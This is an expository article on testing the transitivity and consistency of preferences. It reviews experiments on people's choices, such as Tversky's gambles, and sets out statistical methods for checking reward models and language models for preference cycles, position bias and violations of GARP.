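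For three options, the triangle inequalities describe this polytope exactly. They cut off the two cyclic corners, removing a third of the cube's volume. If we divide the cube into eight equal smaller cubes, one at each corner, weak transitivity instead excludes the two at the cyclic corners, a quarter of the volume. The first adviser's rates lie on the surface of the polytope but inside one of the two excluded cubes, while the second adviser's lie outside the polytope but in a small cube whose corner represents a ranking.

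Five options form ten pairs, so the cube of possible choice rates has ten dimensions. There are 120 rankings of the options and 20 triangle inequalities, two for each set of three options. Choice rates that satisfy all the triangle inequalities always fit some mixture of rankings when there are at most five options, but may not when there are six or more.

For example, suppose a taster compares three red wines and three white wines, each numbered 1 to 3. She always prefers a white to a red with a different number, and chooses at random in every other comparison. Her choices satisfy all the triangle inequalities. But no ranking that fits the choices she always makes can put red 1 above white 1 and also red 2 above white 2, because it must put white 1 above red 2 and white 2 above red 1, which would complete a cycle. Each ranking can therefore put at most one red above the white with the same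 number. If her choices came from such rankings, the rates at which she chose the red in those three pairs would add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.5.

Si notes that the number of inequalities needed grows exponentially with the number of options. A researcher with six options can instead have a computer search for suitable weights on all 720 rankings.

### Why strong transitivity often fails

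A person can violate strong transitivity without showing any sign of a cycle if her opinion of some options varies more than her opinion of others. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C are independent and normally distributed, with means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. A might be a restaurant she loves or hates depending on her mood. On each trial she picks the option with the higher utility at that moment.

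The difference between A and B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 0.1²), or about 3, so she picks A over B about 63 percent of the time. The difference between B and C also has a mean of 1, but its standard deviation is only 0.14, so she almost always picks B. She picks A over C about 75 percent of the time, but strong transitivity would require nearly 100 percent.

Her rates still satisfy the triangle inequality (0.63 + 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.88), as they must when she ranks the options by utility on every trial. They also satisfy weak transitivity, which holds whenever the utilities are jointly normal, because the option with the higher mean is then chosen at least half the time.

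Pooling different people's answers has a similar effect. Si reanalyzed a 2018 experiment by Clithero in which 31 people each chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84 percent of the time and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58 percent of the time, but KitKat beat Fruit Snacks only 61 percent of the time. One explanation is that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. Another is that about half the group prefers fruit snacks to chocolate, while most people prefer KitKat to M&M's.

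Of the 680 possible sets of three snacks, 41.8 percent violated strong transitivity in the pooled data, 10.7 percent violated moderate transitivity and 4.0 percent violated weak transitivity. Differences in taste could explain all of these violations, because the pooled rates for every set of three, four or five snacks fit a population in which each person satisfies strong transitivity but people rank the snacks differently. Si shows that with up to six options, such populations allow exactly the same rates as mixtures of rankings, so testing for one in sets this small is the same as applying the triangle test to a group.

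Another task in the same experiment supports this explanation. Participants said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. For Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 gave the same answer every time. Nine of them always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six always had the opposite preferences. The pooled rates could still hide a few people with cyclic preferences.

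### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 Amos Tversky tried to produce cycles on purpose. He used five gambles, each with one prize and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Participants saw each gamble's chance of winning as a sector of a circle, so neighboring gambles looked much alike. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in chance and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was obvious. He called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Someone who ignores differences of up to 2/24 will choose a over b and b over d for the larger prize, but d over a for the better chance.

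*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes Tversky's experiment. In a first session, 18 students chose three times between each pair of neighboring gambles and between gambles a and e. Tversky kept the eight who mostly chose the larger prize between neighbors but the better chance of winning between a and e. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

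Participant 1 behaved much as Tversky had predicted. The second column below shows how often this person chose the larger prize. The last two columns show the predictions of two models that Ranyard and colleagues fitted later.

| Steps between gambles | Observed rates | Weighing model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, 0.85, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
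| 3 | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

This person chose a over c 70 percent of the time and c over e 60 percent of the time, but a over e only 15 percent of the time. These rates violate weak transitivity. They also violate the triangle inequality, because 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which exceeds the limit of 1. Tversky concluded that five of the eight participants significantly violated weak transitivity.

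### Five analyses of eight people

Other researchers have reached very different conclusions from the same choices.

| Analysis | What it tested | Participants with evidence of a violation, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky (1969) | Weak transitivity | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne (1985) | Weak transitivity, with a corrected test | 1 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | Triangle inequalities | 1, and another on the borderline |
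| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) | Both, with Bayes factors | 6 for weak transitivity, 3 for the triangle inequalities |
| Ranyard and colleagues | Weak transitivity, with a more accurate test | 3 |

Iverson and Falmagne found that Tversky had compared his test statistic with the wrong distribution. The usual chi-squared distribution doesn't apply when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities. If a person's true choice rates lie exactly on the boundary set by one inequality, about half of all samples will satisfy it by chance and give a statistic of zero. The correct distribution is a mixture of chi-squared distributions whose form depends on the shape of the boundary near the data. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction.

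Regenwetter and colleagues then replaced weak transitivity with the triangle inequalities, using the corrected kind of test. Six participants violated at least one inequality, but only participant 3 did so clearly (p = 0.01), while participant 6 was borderline (p = 0.05). The number of violations did not reliably indicate the strength of the evidence. Participant 1 violated six inequalities but had a higher p-value (0.34) than participant 5, who violated only one (0.20). Several small violations can easily come from sampling error, just as ten fair coins tossed 20 times each will rarely all land heads exactly ten times.

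Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, to test each transitive model against one with no limits on the ten rates. The results can differ sharply from those of a significance test. For participant 2, Ranyard and colleagues report a p-value of 0.10 for weak transitivity, too high to reject it, but a Bayes factor of about 30 to 1 against it. The significance test uses only the allowed rates that fit best, which include a rate of exactly one half when the observed choices form a cycle. The Bayes factor averages over all the rates that weak transitivity allows, and most of them fit this person's choices badly.

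Participants 3 and 6 are the hardest to reconcile with transitive preferences. Participant 3 chose a over d 60 percent of the time and d over e every time, but a over e only 25 percent of the time. The majority choices form a cycle, which a single ranking with errors can't produce, and the triangle sum is 1.35, which a mixture of rankings can't produce. A mixture of rankings with errors can't produce this pattern either if the chance of an error on a pair is below one half and doesn't depend on which option the person prefers at the time. Such errors pull every rate toward one half, which lowers the triangle sum in a majority cycle. So if participant 3's true rates were close to the observed ones, some of the preferences were probably cyclic.

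### Replications

Two such people among 18 volunteers would not make intransitivity common, especially since the gambles were designed to create cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a second set with equal average payoffs, and a third with prizes such as movie rentals and paperback books. Each student made 818 choices. One student significantly violated the triangle inequalities with both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did with the non-cash prizes. Across 18 students and three sets, that is two violations in 54 tests, about what chance would produce at the 5 percent level.

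In a simulation to estimate its power, the test rejected the mixture model for 76.6 percent of choosers whose choice rates were drawn at random from outside the polytope. This doesn't show that the test can detect mild cycles, because rates drawn at random from ten dimensions are mostly far from any mixture of rankings, and none of the simulated records satisfied all the inequalities. Participant 1, who followed Tversky's predicted pattern closely, still had a p-value of 0.34.

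Ranyard and colleagues gained sensitivity by testing specific intransitive models. In the weighing model, which simplifies another of Tversky's ideas, a person weighs the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, and the balance shifts steadily as the gambles get farther apart. For participant 1, the log odds of choosing the larger prize are 2.52 − 0.98 × the number of steps. In the threshold model, a version of the lexicographic semiorder, the rate of choosing the larger prize changes abruptly at one point. The weighing model fits participant 1 and most of the people with cyclic patterns much better. These people seem to have weighed both differences rather than ignored the small ones.

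Ranyard and colleagues had data for 90 people from Tversky's study and four replications. For 26 of them, the best-supported model was one of these two, and its estimates violated both weak transitivity and the triangle inequalities. For another 15, the estimates violated only weak transitivity. The experimenters had selected 13 of the 90 people because their answers were cyclic. Without those 13, the counts are 19 and 12.

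These shares are probably too high, because both models can also produce transitive choices. Ranyard and colleagues classified each person by a best estimate, and some of those estimates may have been only barely intransitive.

Their prediction test is more convincing. In four of the studies, they could predict from a person's answers in one set of choices whether she would violate weak transitivity in another. An intransitive model had strong support for 20 of the 29 people they expected to violate it, but for only 5 of the other 31. Random errors would not carry over from one set of choices to another in this way.

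### True preferences and errors

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for cycles is weak but objects to testing choice rates at all. Suppose a woman compares each pair of A, B and C once in each of 100 blocks of trials. In 66 blocks she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the other 34 she makes the opposite choices. Every block contains a cycle, but her rates of choosing A over B, B over C, and A over C are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.34. These are almost the same as the first adviser's rates, and they satisfy the triangle inequality. Rates that pass the test therefore show only that some mixture of rankings could have produced them.

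Birnbaum recommends analyzing the pattern of answers within each block. In his true-and-error model, a person has fixed preferences throughout a block, which may or may not be transitive, and makes independent errors. The researcher measures the errors by asking each question twice per block. If p is the probability that she truly prefers S to R, and e is the probability of an error on that pair, then

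- she picks S both times with probability p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- she gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e)

The second formula doesn't contain p, so the researcher can estimate the error rate without knowing her preferences. If her two answers differ 18 percent of the time, e is 0.10, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. She would then choose the worse option 10 percent of the time even if she never truly preferred it. The mixture model doesn't allow for errors, so a researcher with enough data would reject it for a person who occasionally picks an obviously worse gamble.

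Three pairs allow eight patterns of answers, and the model gives a probability for each. Someone who truly ranks A above B above C will show the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A if she errs only on the last pair. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the error rates on the three pairs, the probability of this is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)e₃. The researcher weights such terms by the probability of each possible true preference, adds them up, and finds the weights and error rates that best fit the data.

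Birnbaum gives a made-up example of a person who answers three choice questions in each of 200 blocks. Her choice rates of 0.795, 0.600 and 0.595 satisfy both weak transitivity and the triangle inequality. Yet her answers form the same cycle in 71 blocks, when only about 55 would be expected if the three answers were independent. The best explanation is that she truly had cyclic preferences in 66 percent of the blocks and a ranking in the rest. No version of the model with only transitive preferences comes close to fitting.

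The tests used by Regenwetter and colleagues treat each choice as an independent draw. Birnbaum checked this assumption on data from their replication by measuring how similar each student's answers were in different rounds. For 15 of the 18 students, rounds that were farther apart were less similar, a pattern with a probability of about 0.004 by chance. Tastes or habits apparently drifted during the experiment. The drift makes the p-values unreliable, but the triangle inequality doesn't require independence. If a person has some ranking on every trial, her average choice rates satisfy the inequality however slowly the ranking changes.

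The true-and-error model allows preferences to change between blocks of choices but not within one, so it can misclassify the choices of someone who changes her mind during a block.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez applied the model to 327 people who chose between versions of Tversky's gambles with prizes 100 times larger, and estimated that only about 1 percent had truly cyclic preferences. They also tested the lexicographic semiorder directly. A person who compares gambles one feature at a time would ignore the chance of the larger payment when it is the same in both gambles, so raising it equally in both shouldn't change her choice. But about 95 percent of people preferred a gamble that paid $4.25 with a 5 percent chance and $3.25 otherwise to one that paid $7.25 with a 5 percent chance and $1.25 otherwise. When the chance of the larger payment rose to 95 percent in both gambles, only 7 percent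 still preferred the first.

Birnbaum nevertheless suspects that a few of Tversky's participants had cycles, because two nearly equal sectors of a circle can look identical. If so, their cycles resemble those of the coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two.

### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to separate preferences from noise by measuring how long people take to choose. People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option and make more errors when they are nearly indifferent, so errors should tend to be slow. If every choice in a cycle is fast, the cycle is less likely to be due to error.

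They turn this idea into a theorem that requires no particular formula for utility or noise. Let P(x, y) be the share of trials in which a person picks x over y, and let F(x, y)(t) be the share of those choices that she makes within t seconds. The data reveal that she prefers x to y if, for every t,

P(x, y) × F(x, y)(t) ≥ P(y, x) × F(y, x)(t)

For x to be preferred to y, x must have at least as many choices as y by every deadline t the researcher could set, so a majority over the whole experiment isn't enough. The preference is strict if x also has more choices than y by at least one deadline.

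In the brain-imaging study by Kalenscher and co-authors, Participant 26 chose a 29 percent chance of $500 over a 32 percent chance of $475 in 55 percent of trials, the $475 gamble over a 35 percent chance of $450 in 80 percent, and the $450 gamble over the $500 one in 60 percent. These majority choices form a cycle. But in the last comparison, the participant chose the $500 gamble more often at some deadlines, so the method can't establish that preference, and the cycle may be noise.

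Participant 27 had a similar cycle, with rates of 65, 90 and 60 percent, and the majority option led at every deadline in all three comparisons. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that this person's preferences are truly cyclic. The participant more often chose the better chance between neighboring gambles and the larger prize between gambles farther apart, which is the reverse of the cycle Tversky predicted.

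They applied the method to all 30 people in Kalenscher's study and to 60 people in a 2015 experiment by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, in which each person chose 48 times between each of 20 pairs of gambles. They considered every possible loop of options and kept the loops in which the method could establish every preference.

| | Davis-Stober and co-authors | Kalenscher and co-authors |
|---|---|---|
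| Loops with every preference established, mean per person | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those loops that were cyclic, mean per person | 19% | 14% |
| Share of weak-transitivity violations confirmed as cyclic, median person | 18% | 29% |

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this conclusive evidence of nontransitive preferences. That seems too strong, because the theorem assumes the true choice rates and response times are known, and Kalenscher's study recorded only about 20 choices per pair. Participant 27's rate of 60 percent means about 12 choices out of 20, and someone with no preference would have about a one in four chance of picking that option at least 12 times.

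The theorem also assumes that response times depend on the strength of preference. Suppose the first adviser takes equally long to answer whichever place she picks, because she only has to remember which building she is in. In each comparison, the place she picks two thirds of the time will lead at every deadline, so the method will classify her preferences as cyclic even though she has a ranking every day.

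## How to test a learned model on sampled options

Some learned models can't fail certain consistency tests because of how they are built. A tester should therefore work out which axioms the design guarantees and test one that the model could violate.

| Type of model | Guaranteed by the design | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that scores each option separately | Transitivity | Whether scores change with the wording |
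| Preference model that reads two options together | Nothing about cycles | Transitivity |
| Logit choice model with fixed utilities | Transitivity, independence of irrelevant alternatives, regularity | Only how well it predicts real choices |
| Choice model whose utilities depend on the menu | Neither independence nor regularity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives, regularity |
| Demand forecaster with no built-in utility function | Nothing | GARP |
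| Prompted language model | Nothing | Transitivity, independence or GARP, depending on the task |

### Rewards and cycles

A model that scores each answer separately can't produce a cycle of preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove the converse for majority preferences over a finite set of answers to a prompt, with no exact ties. If those preferences contain no cycle, some reward function gives the majority's choice the higher score in every pair. One such function scores each answer by the number of other answers it beats. The same proof applies to preferences that come from a pairwise model instead of a majority. Checking every triple of answers for a cycle is enough, as it is for a human judge.

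A reward model's lack of cycles is therefore no evidence about the people who supplied its training data. Even if each of them has a consistent ranking, their majority preferences may form a cycle, as the adviser's combined choices of meeting place did. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6 percent of the ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three answers led to a majority cycle. A reward model trained on such data will still rank the answers, so it must contradict the majority on at least one pair.

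The theorem concerns only which answer wins. Most reward models also predict how often it wins, using the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the log odds of preferring A to B equal the difference between their scores. Under this formula, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If the odds are 9 to 1 that A beats B and 9 to 1 that B beats C, they must be 81 to 1 that A beats C. A pairwise model that instead gives 9 to 1 for A over C is still transitive, but no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce its predictions.

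A language model that grades each answer from 1 to 7 can't produce cycles either, provided the tester records one grade per answer. If the model grades the answers again for every comparison, random variation in the grades can create cycles.

### Models that can cycle

Some developers want a preference model to be able to represent cycles. One design, PairRM, reads both answers together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, instead add a cyclic term to an ordinary reward difference. The log odds of preferring answer i to answer j are

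r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀ W vⱼ

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are lists of numbers the model computes for the two answers. The matrix W is skew-symmetric, so swapping the answers reverses the sign of the last term.

In the simplest case, each answer has a position on a circle, and the cyclic term is the sine of the angle from one answer to the other. If A, B and C are evenly spaced, the term adds 0.87 to the log odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A. With equal rewards, each preference has a probability of about 70 percent, so the three form a cycle. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the log odds of C over A are −2 + 0.87 = −1.13, so A beats C and there is no cycle. A model of this kind may therefore produce cycles often among answers of similar quality and never among answers of very different quality.

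Huang and colleagues report small gains from the cyclic term. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick out good answers, the best version scored 57.6 percent with a small base model, compared with 55.9 percent for an ordinary reward model. With a larger base model, the scores were 71.0 and 70.1 percent. The benchmark doesn't measure how often the trained model cycles, so a tester would have to measure that separately.

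### Menus and budgets

Two axioms apply to models that choose from longer menus. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is added. Regularity requires only that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.

Suppose a model predicts that half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. The city then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. If the model now predicts 50 percent for the car and 25 percent for each bus, the odds of the car against the red bus have risen from 1 to 2, which violates independence. But the prediction is sensible, and it satisfies regularity. If the model instead predicts that adding a slower bus at the same fare will raise the red bus's share to 60 percent, the prediction violates both independence and regularity. Every random utility model satisfies regularity, so violating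 it rules out the whole class, whereas violating independence may only mean that some options are close substitutes.

A tester can check whether a demand forecaster's predicted baskets satisfy GARP. But a forecaster of a whole town's purchases may fail the test even if every household is consistent, for much the same reason that majority preferences can cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent.

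### The procedure

The same steps work for triples, menus and budgets.

1. Fix the population of options, such as 1,200 answers to users' questions. The result will describe only this population. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used a grid of 170 investment portfolios, with expected returns from 2 to 18 percent and standard deviations from 10 to 55 percent.
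2. Draw triples, menus or budgets from it at random, before seeing any of the model's answers.
3. Ask each question with the options in different orders and in several wordings. Start a new session each time, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
4. Repeat each question, or read the probabilities of the possible answers directly.
5. Compute the index, such as the share of triples that are cyclic or the CCEI.
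6. Compute the same index for random or shuffled answers.

The number of queries grows quickly. If the tester asks about all three pairs in each of 400 triples, using two orders, three wordings and ten repetitions, the test needs 400 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 72,000 answers.

Reading a language model's probabilities can save most of this work. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If these probabilities are available, one query gives the exact chance of each answer, whereas estimating it to within one percentage point from repeated answers could take almost 10,000 queries. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) also found the probabilities useful when language models judged pairs of texts. The probability-weighted average of a model's possible judgments matched human preferences better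 than its single likeliest judgment in 92 of 120 comparisons.

This shortcut doesn't work well if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the final probabilities depend on the reasoning in that one run. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o chose between two texts, written reasoning reduced the average standard deviation of its judgments from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another run might reach the opposite answer with equal certainty, so the tester has to repeat the whole response, including the reasoning.

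### The order of the options

Many language models favor an option because of its place in the list, and this can hide cycles as well as create them. Suppose a model always picks the option listed first. If the tester asks "A or B", "B or C" and "A or C", the model answers A, B and A, which fits the ranking A, B, C. If the last question is "C or A" instead, the model answers C, and the three answers form a cycle.

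Position bias also changes the benchmark. Random answers make a quarter of triples cyclic only if each option in a pair is equally likely to be chosen. If the tester always lists the options in alphabetical order and the model picks the first one 90 percent of the time regardless of content, only 9 percent of triples will be cyclic. A tester who compared this with 25 percent would wrongly conclude that the model was ranking the options. Shuffling the "first" and "second" answers among the questions gives the right benchmark, because it keeps the position bias but removes any connection between the answers and the options.

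The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average. Buchanan and Foster do this with log odds. Suppose portfolio X's content gives it an advantage of 1 over portfolio Y in log odds, and being listed first adds 1.5 to the log odds of choosing an option. With X first, the log odds of choosing the first option are 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. With Y first, they are −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. Half the difference is (2.5 − 0.5)/2 = 1, which is X's advantage without the effect of order.

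But this model would pick the first option both times. A user who asks only once may never see the preference that the corrected figure describes, so the tester should also report how often the order of the options alone determines the answer.

Menus of three or more options have the same problem. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two Llama 3 models rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C with D and checked whether the order of A and B reversed. When the replaced answer was listed last, the order reversed in 10.5 percent of cases for the smaller model and 7.1 percent for the larger one. When it was listed first, the rates were 17.0 and 13.5 percent. The effect of an "irrelevant" option therefore depended partly on its position, so testing only one arrangement would have given a misleading rate.

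### From a count to a rate

Suppose 12 of 400 independently drawn triples are cyclic. The estimated rate is 3 percent, far below the 25 percent expected if each choice were a coin flip. Wilson's method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.7 to 5.2 percent. The simpler formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 1.3 to 4.7 percent, but it is less accurate for rare events.

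Even if none of the sampled triples is cyclic, the true rate of cycles may be above zero. If that rate is p, the probability of finding no cycles in n triples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Finding no cycles in 400 triples therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 0.75 percent.

The tester also has to state which triples the rate of cycles is calculated over. Some researchers count only those in which the model prefers A to B and B to C, or the reverse of both, and then check A against C. Random answers fail this check half the time, compared with a quarter of the time when all triples are counted. The rate is also higher for models that are mostly consistent. If the labels A, B and C are assigned at random, every cycle passes this filter but only a third of consistent triples do, so a rate of 3 percent among all triples becomes 0.03/(0.03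 + 0.97/3), or about 8.5 percent.

The percentage of triples that are cyclic is more informative than whether any cycle exists. Thirty options contain 4,060 triples, so even a rate of 0.1 percent would produce about four cycles. Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three people rank the options independently and at random, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of options grows.

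### Triples that share options

Drawing 400 triples with no options in common requires 1,200 options and 1,200 comparisons. Comparing every pair of 30 options takes only 435 comparisons and yields 4,060 triples, but these triples are not independent, because each option appears in 406 of them and each comparison in 28.

Suppose a tenth of the answers in the population are ambiguous, and a triple is cyclic 10 percent of the time if it contains at least one ambiguous answer and never otherwise. A sample of 30 answers will contain three ambiguous ones on average, but it could easily contain one or five. The share of cyclic triples would be about 1.0 percent with one, 2.8 percent with three and 4.3 percent with five. A tester who found 2.8 percent and treated the 4,060 triples as independent would report an interval of 2.3 to 3.3 percent, which is much too narrow.

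A bootstrap over options allows for this.

1. Draw 30 options from the 30, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Form all triples of different options from this new list, counting a triple more than once if its options were drawn more than once.
3. Calculate the share that are cyclic.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

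The method works poorly with only a few options. If each prompt has its own set of answers, the tester should resample whole prompts, because answers to the same prompt appear in the same triples.

### Near-ties

A model can look inconsistent just because its preferences between the options are weak. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C but picks the better option only 60 percent of the time in each pair. If the tester asks about each pair once, 24 percent of such triples will be cyclic, almost as many as with coin flips. Taking the majority of 25 answers for each pair reduces this to about 13 percent, and the majority of 101 answers to about 2 percent. If the options are exactly equal, repetition doesn't help, because the majority is equally likely to favor either option.

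Letting the model declare a tie may not help much either. Tripathi and colleagues gave four models pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well, and told them to choose "C" if the answers were tied. They chose "C" only 2.4 to 7.3 percent of the time. When the models scored each answer separately, they gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93 percent of cases.

Testers can set a margin in advance and count a cycle only if the model prefers one option by more than that margin in all three comparisons. They should report the resulting rate alongside the overall rate, because it leaves out close decisions, where the model may be least reliable.

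Order also matters most when the options are nearly tied. Buchanan and Foster measured how often seven models picked the same position, first or second, after the two portfolios swapped places. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14 percent of pairs when the model had to trade return against risk, and in 42 percent when the portfolios were about equally attractive. Elsewhere, they argue that position bias has no economic consequence because it affects only identical portfolios, but the 14 percent rate contradicts this.

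For pairs with a clearly better portfolio, the count was 0 of 1,260, with a reported interval of 0 to 0.3 percent. That interval treats all 1,260 comparisons as independent, but they are the same 180 pairs shown to seven models. For pairs of this kind in general, 180 pairs support only an upper bound of about 3/180, or 1.7 percent.

### Random sampling and adversarial search

Random sampling estimates how common inconsistency is, while a deliberate search tests whether it exists at all. Suppose one triple in a thousand is cyclic. A random sample of 400 has a 67 percent chance of missing every cycle, but someone who suspects which options cause trouble may find one in minutes. Tversky designed his gambles to find such cycles. If a search finds 12 cycles after trying a million triples, they prove that the model can be inconsistent, but they can't be used to estimate how often it will be.

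Andrews suggests having a second model propose new choice problems based on the first model's earlier mistakes. This could be an efficient way to find weaknesses, particularly if someone might exploit them for money. But the tester needs fresh problems drawn at random to learn whether a repair has worked in general, because the repaired model may have improved only on the kinds of problem the search found.

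### Wordings and roles

Suppose a model ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst when the prompt says "choose", and C, B, A when it says "select". Its choices contain no cycles under either wording. But if the tester picks one of the two wordings at random for each comparison, each answer is equally likely to go either way, and a quarter of the triples will be cyclic on average.

Andrews would count contradictions between choices made under different wordings. That seems right if the claim is that the model has one ranking of the options, because the options haven't changed. The wordings must mean the same thing, which people can check before the test. A paraphrase that turns "a risky investment" into "a gamble" may describe a different option. The best practice is to report the contradiction rate both within each wording and across wordings, since a developer would fix the two problems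 differently.

Buchanan and Foster tested seven models in three wordings and calculated transitivity separately within each wording. The scores were high, from 0.89 to 1.00, but the estimates of risk aversion changed with the wording. For Ministral 3, a small model from Mistral, the estimate was 0.0114 in the main wording and 0.0043 in the other two. Under their formula, a chooser with risk aversion above 0.0067 prefers a portfolio with a return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 15 percent to one with 10 and 30 percent. The model's fitted preference between these two portfolios therefore reverses when the main wording is replaced by either of the others, although its choices are almost perfectly transitive in the main wording.

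A model told to act as a cautious retiree should answer differently from one told to act as a professional gambler. Andrews therefore recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that batch. The tester should still report the role, because it may affect the result even within a batch. Andrews cites a 2025 finding by Wen that giving models specialist personas, such as "economist", substantially reduced their compliance with GARP.

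Contradictions between roles matter if the role should be irrelevant. For example, a shopping assistant has no stable ranking of laptops if it ranks the same ones differently when prompted as "a helpful assistant" and as "an expert assistant".

### Drawing prices for budget tests

Choices can have a CCEI of 1 and still violate GARP if the violation involves an exact tie. Ties have probability zero under Andrews's conditions. These require that prices be drawn independently from a continuous range, that incomes be fixed or drawn independently of prices, and that the model spend its whole budget and respond only to the current question.

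A tie occurs only if pₜ · xₛ, the cost at question t's prices of the basket the model chose in question s, exactly equals the budget wₜ. With two goods, the prices that satisfy this equation form a line in the plane of all possible prices. Prices drawn from a continuous range land on any given line with probability zero. The independence conditions ensure that xₛ and wₜ fix the line before the tester draws pₜ.

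Without ties, every step in a GARP violation is strict. Suppose two choices contradict each other, and the rejected baskets would have cost 80 and 95 percent of what the model spent. The contradiction remains for every e above 0.95, so the CCEI is at most 0.95. The same argument works for longer cycles, because the largest ratio of a rejected basket's cost to the amount spent is still below 1. So, with probability one, a CCEI of 1 means that GARP holds.

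A tester of language models has to take care to meet these conditions. If all the questions appear in one conversation, a choice may depend on earlier prices. Models also tend to answer in round quantities that don't use up the budget, so it is better to ask what share of the budget to spend on each good and calculate the quantities from that. Ties are unlikely but still possible, because prices in a prompt have a limited number of digits. Adversarial problems violate the conditions because their prices depend on earlier choices. In all these cases the tester can check GARP as well as computing the CCEI.

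Avoiding ties doesn't make a test powerful, so the tester should also simulate random choosers on the same budgets before querying the model.

### A protocol with six indices

Buchanan and Foster combined many of these steps in a test of 12 language models, seven with downloadable weights and five commercial. In each question, the model chose between portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, and had to answer with a single letter. They read the answer probabilities directly from the downloadable models. They usually asked the commercial models each question 20 to 50 times, but Google's model provided probabilities for most of the tests.

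| Index | Menu | Score | Range across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two portfolios | Probability that the answer is one of the listed letters | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | The same portfolio listed twice | 1 minus the difference between the two letters' probabilities, divided by their sum | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | One portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | Share of menus in which it is the more likely choice | 1.00 for all |
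| Transitivity | The three pairs from a set of three portfolios | Share of chains (A over B, B over C) in which A also beats C | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | A middle portfolio against steps on a path from a worse one to a better one | Share of paths on which the preference switches | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Two portfolios, with and without a third that is worse than both | 2/(1 + the factor by which the odds between the two change) | 0.12 to 0.92 |

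For example, if a model gives two identical portfolios probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its reflexivity is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the odds of A against B are 3 to 1 without the third portfolio and 1 to 1 with it, they change by a factor of 3, and the independence score is 2/4 = 0.5.

The models never preferred a clearly worse portfolio and seldom cycled. Eleven of the 12 had transitivity scores of at least 0.957, and the other, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored 0.857. Buchanan and Foster estimated Haiku's probabilities from 25 answers per menu, so near-ties may account for some of its cycles, although both OpenAI models scored 1.00 with the same number of answers. The scores have no confidence intervals, and small differences between them mean little. A retrained model tested later failed 5 of 120 chains, for a score of 0.958. Even if the chains were independent, the confidence interval for its failure rate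 would run from about 2 to 9 percent.

The reflexivity and independence scores are harder to interpret, because a model can get a perfect score on both by ignoring the portfolios. If it gave every letter the same probability, identical portfolios would have equal chances of being chosen, and adding a third option would never change the odds between the first two. The model would also get a perfect completeness score.

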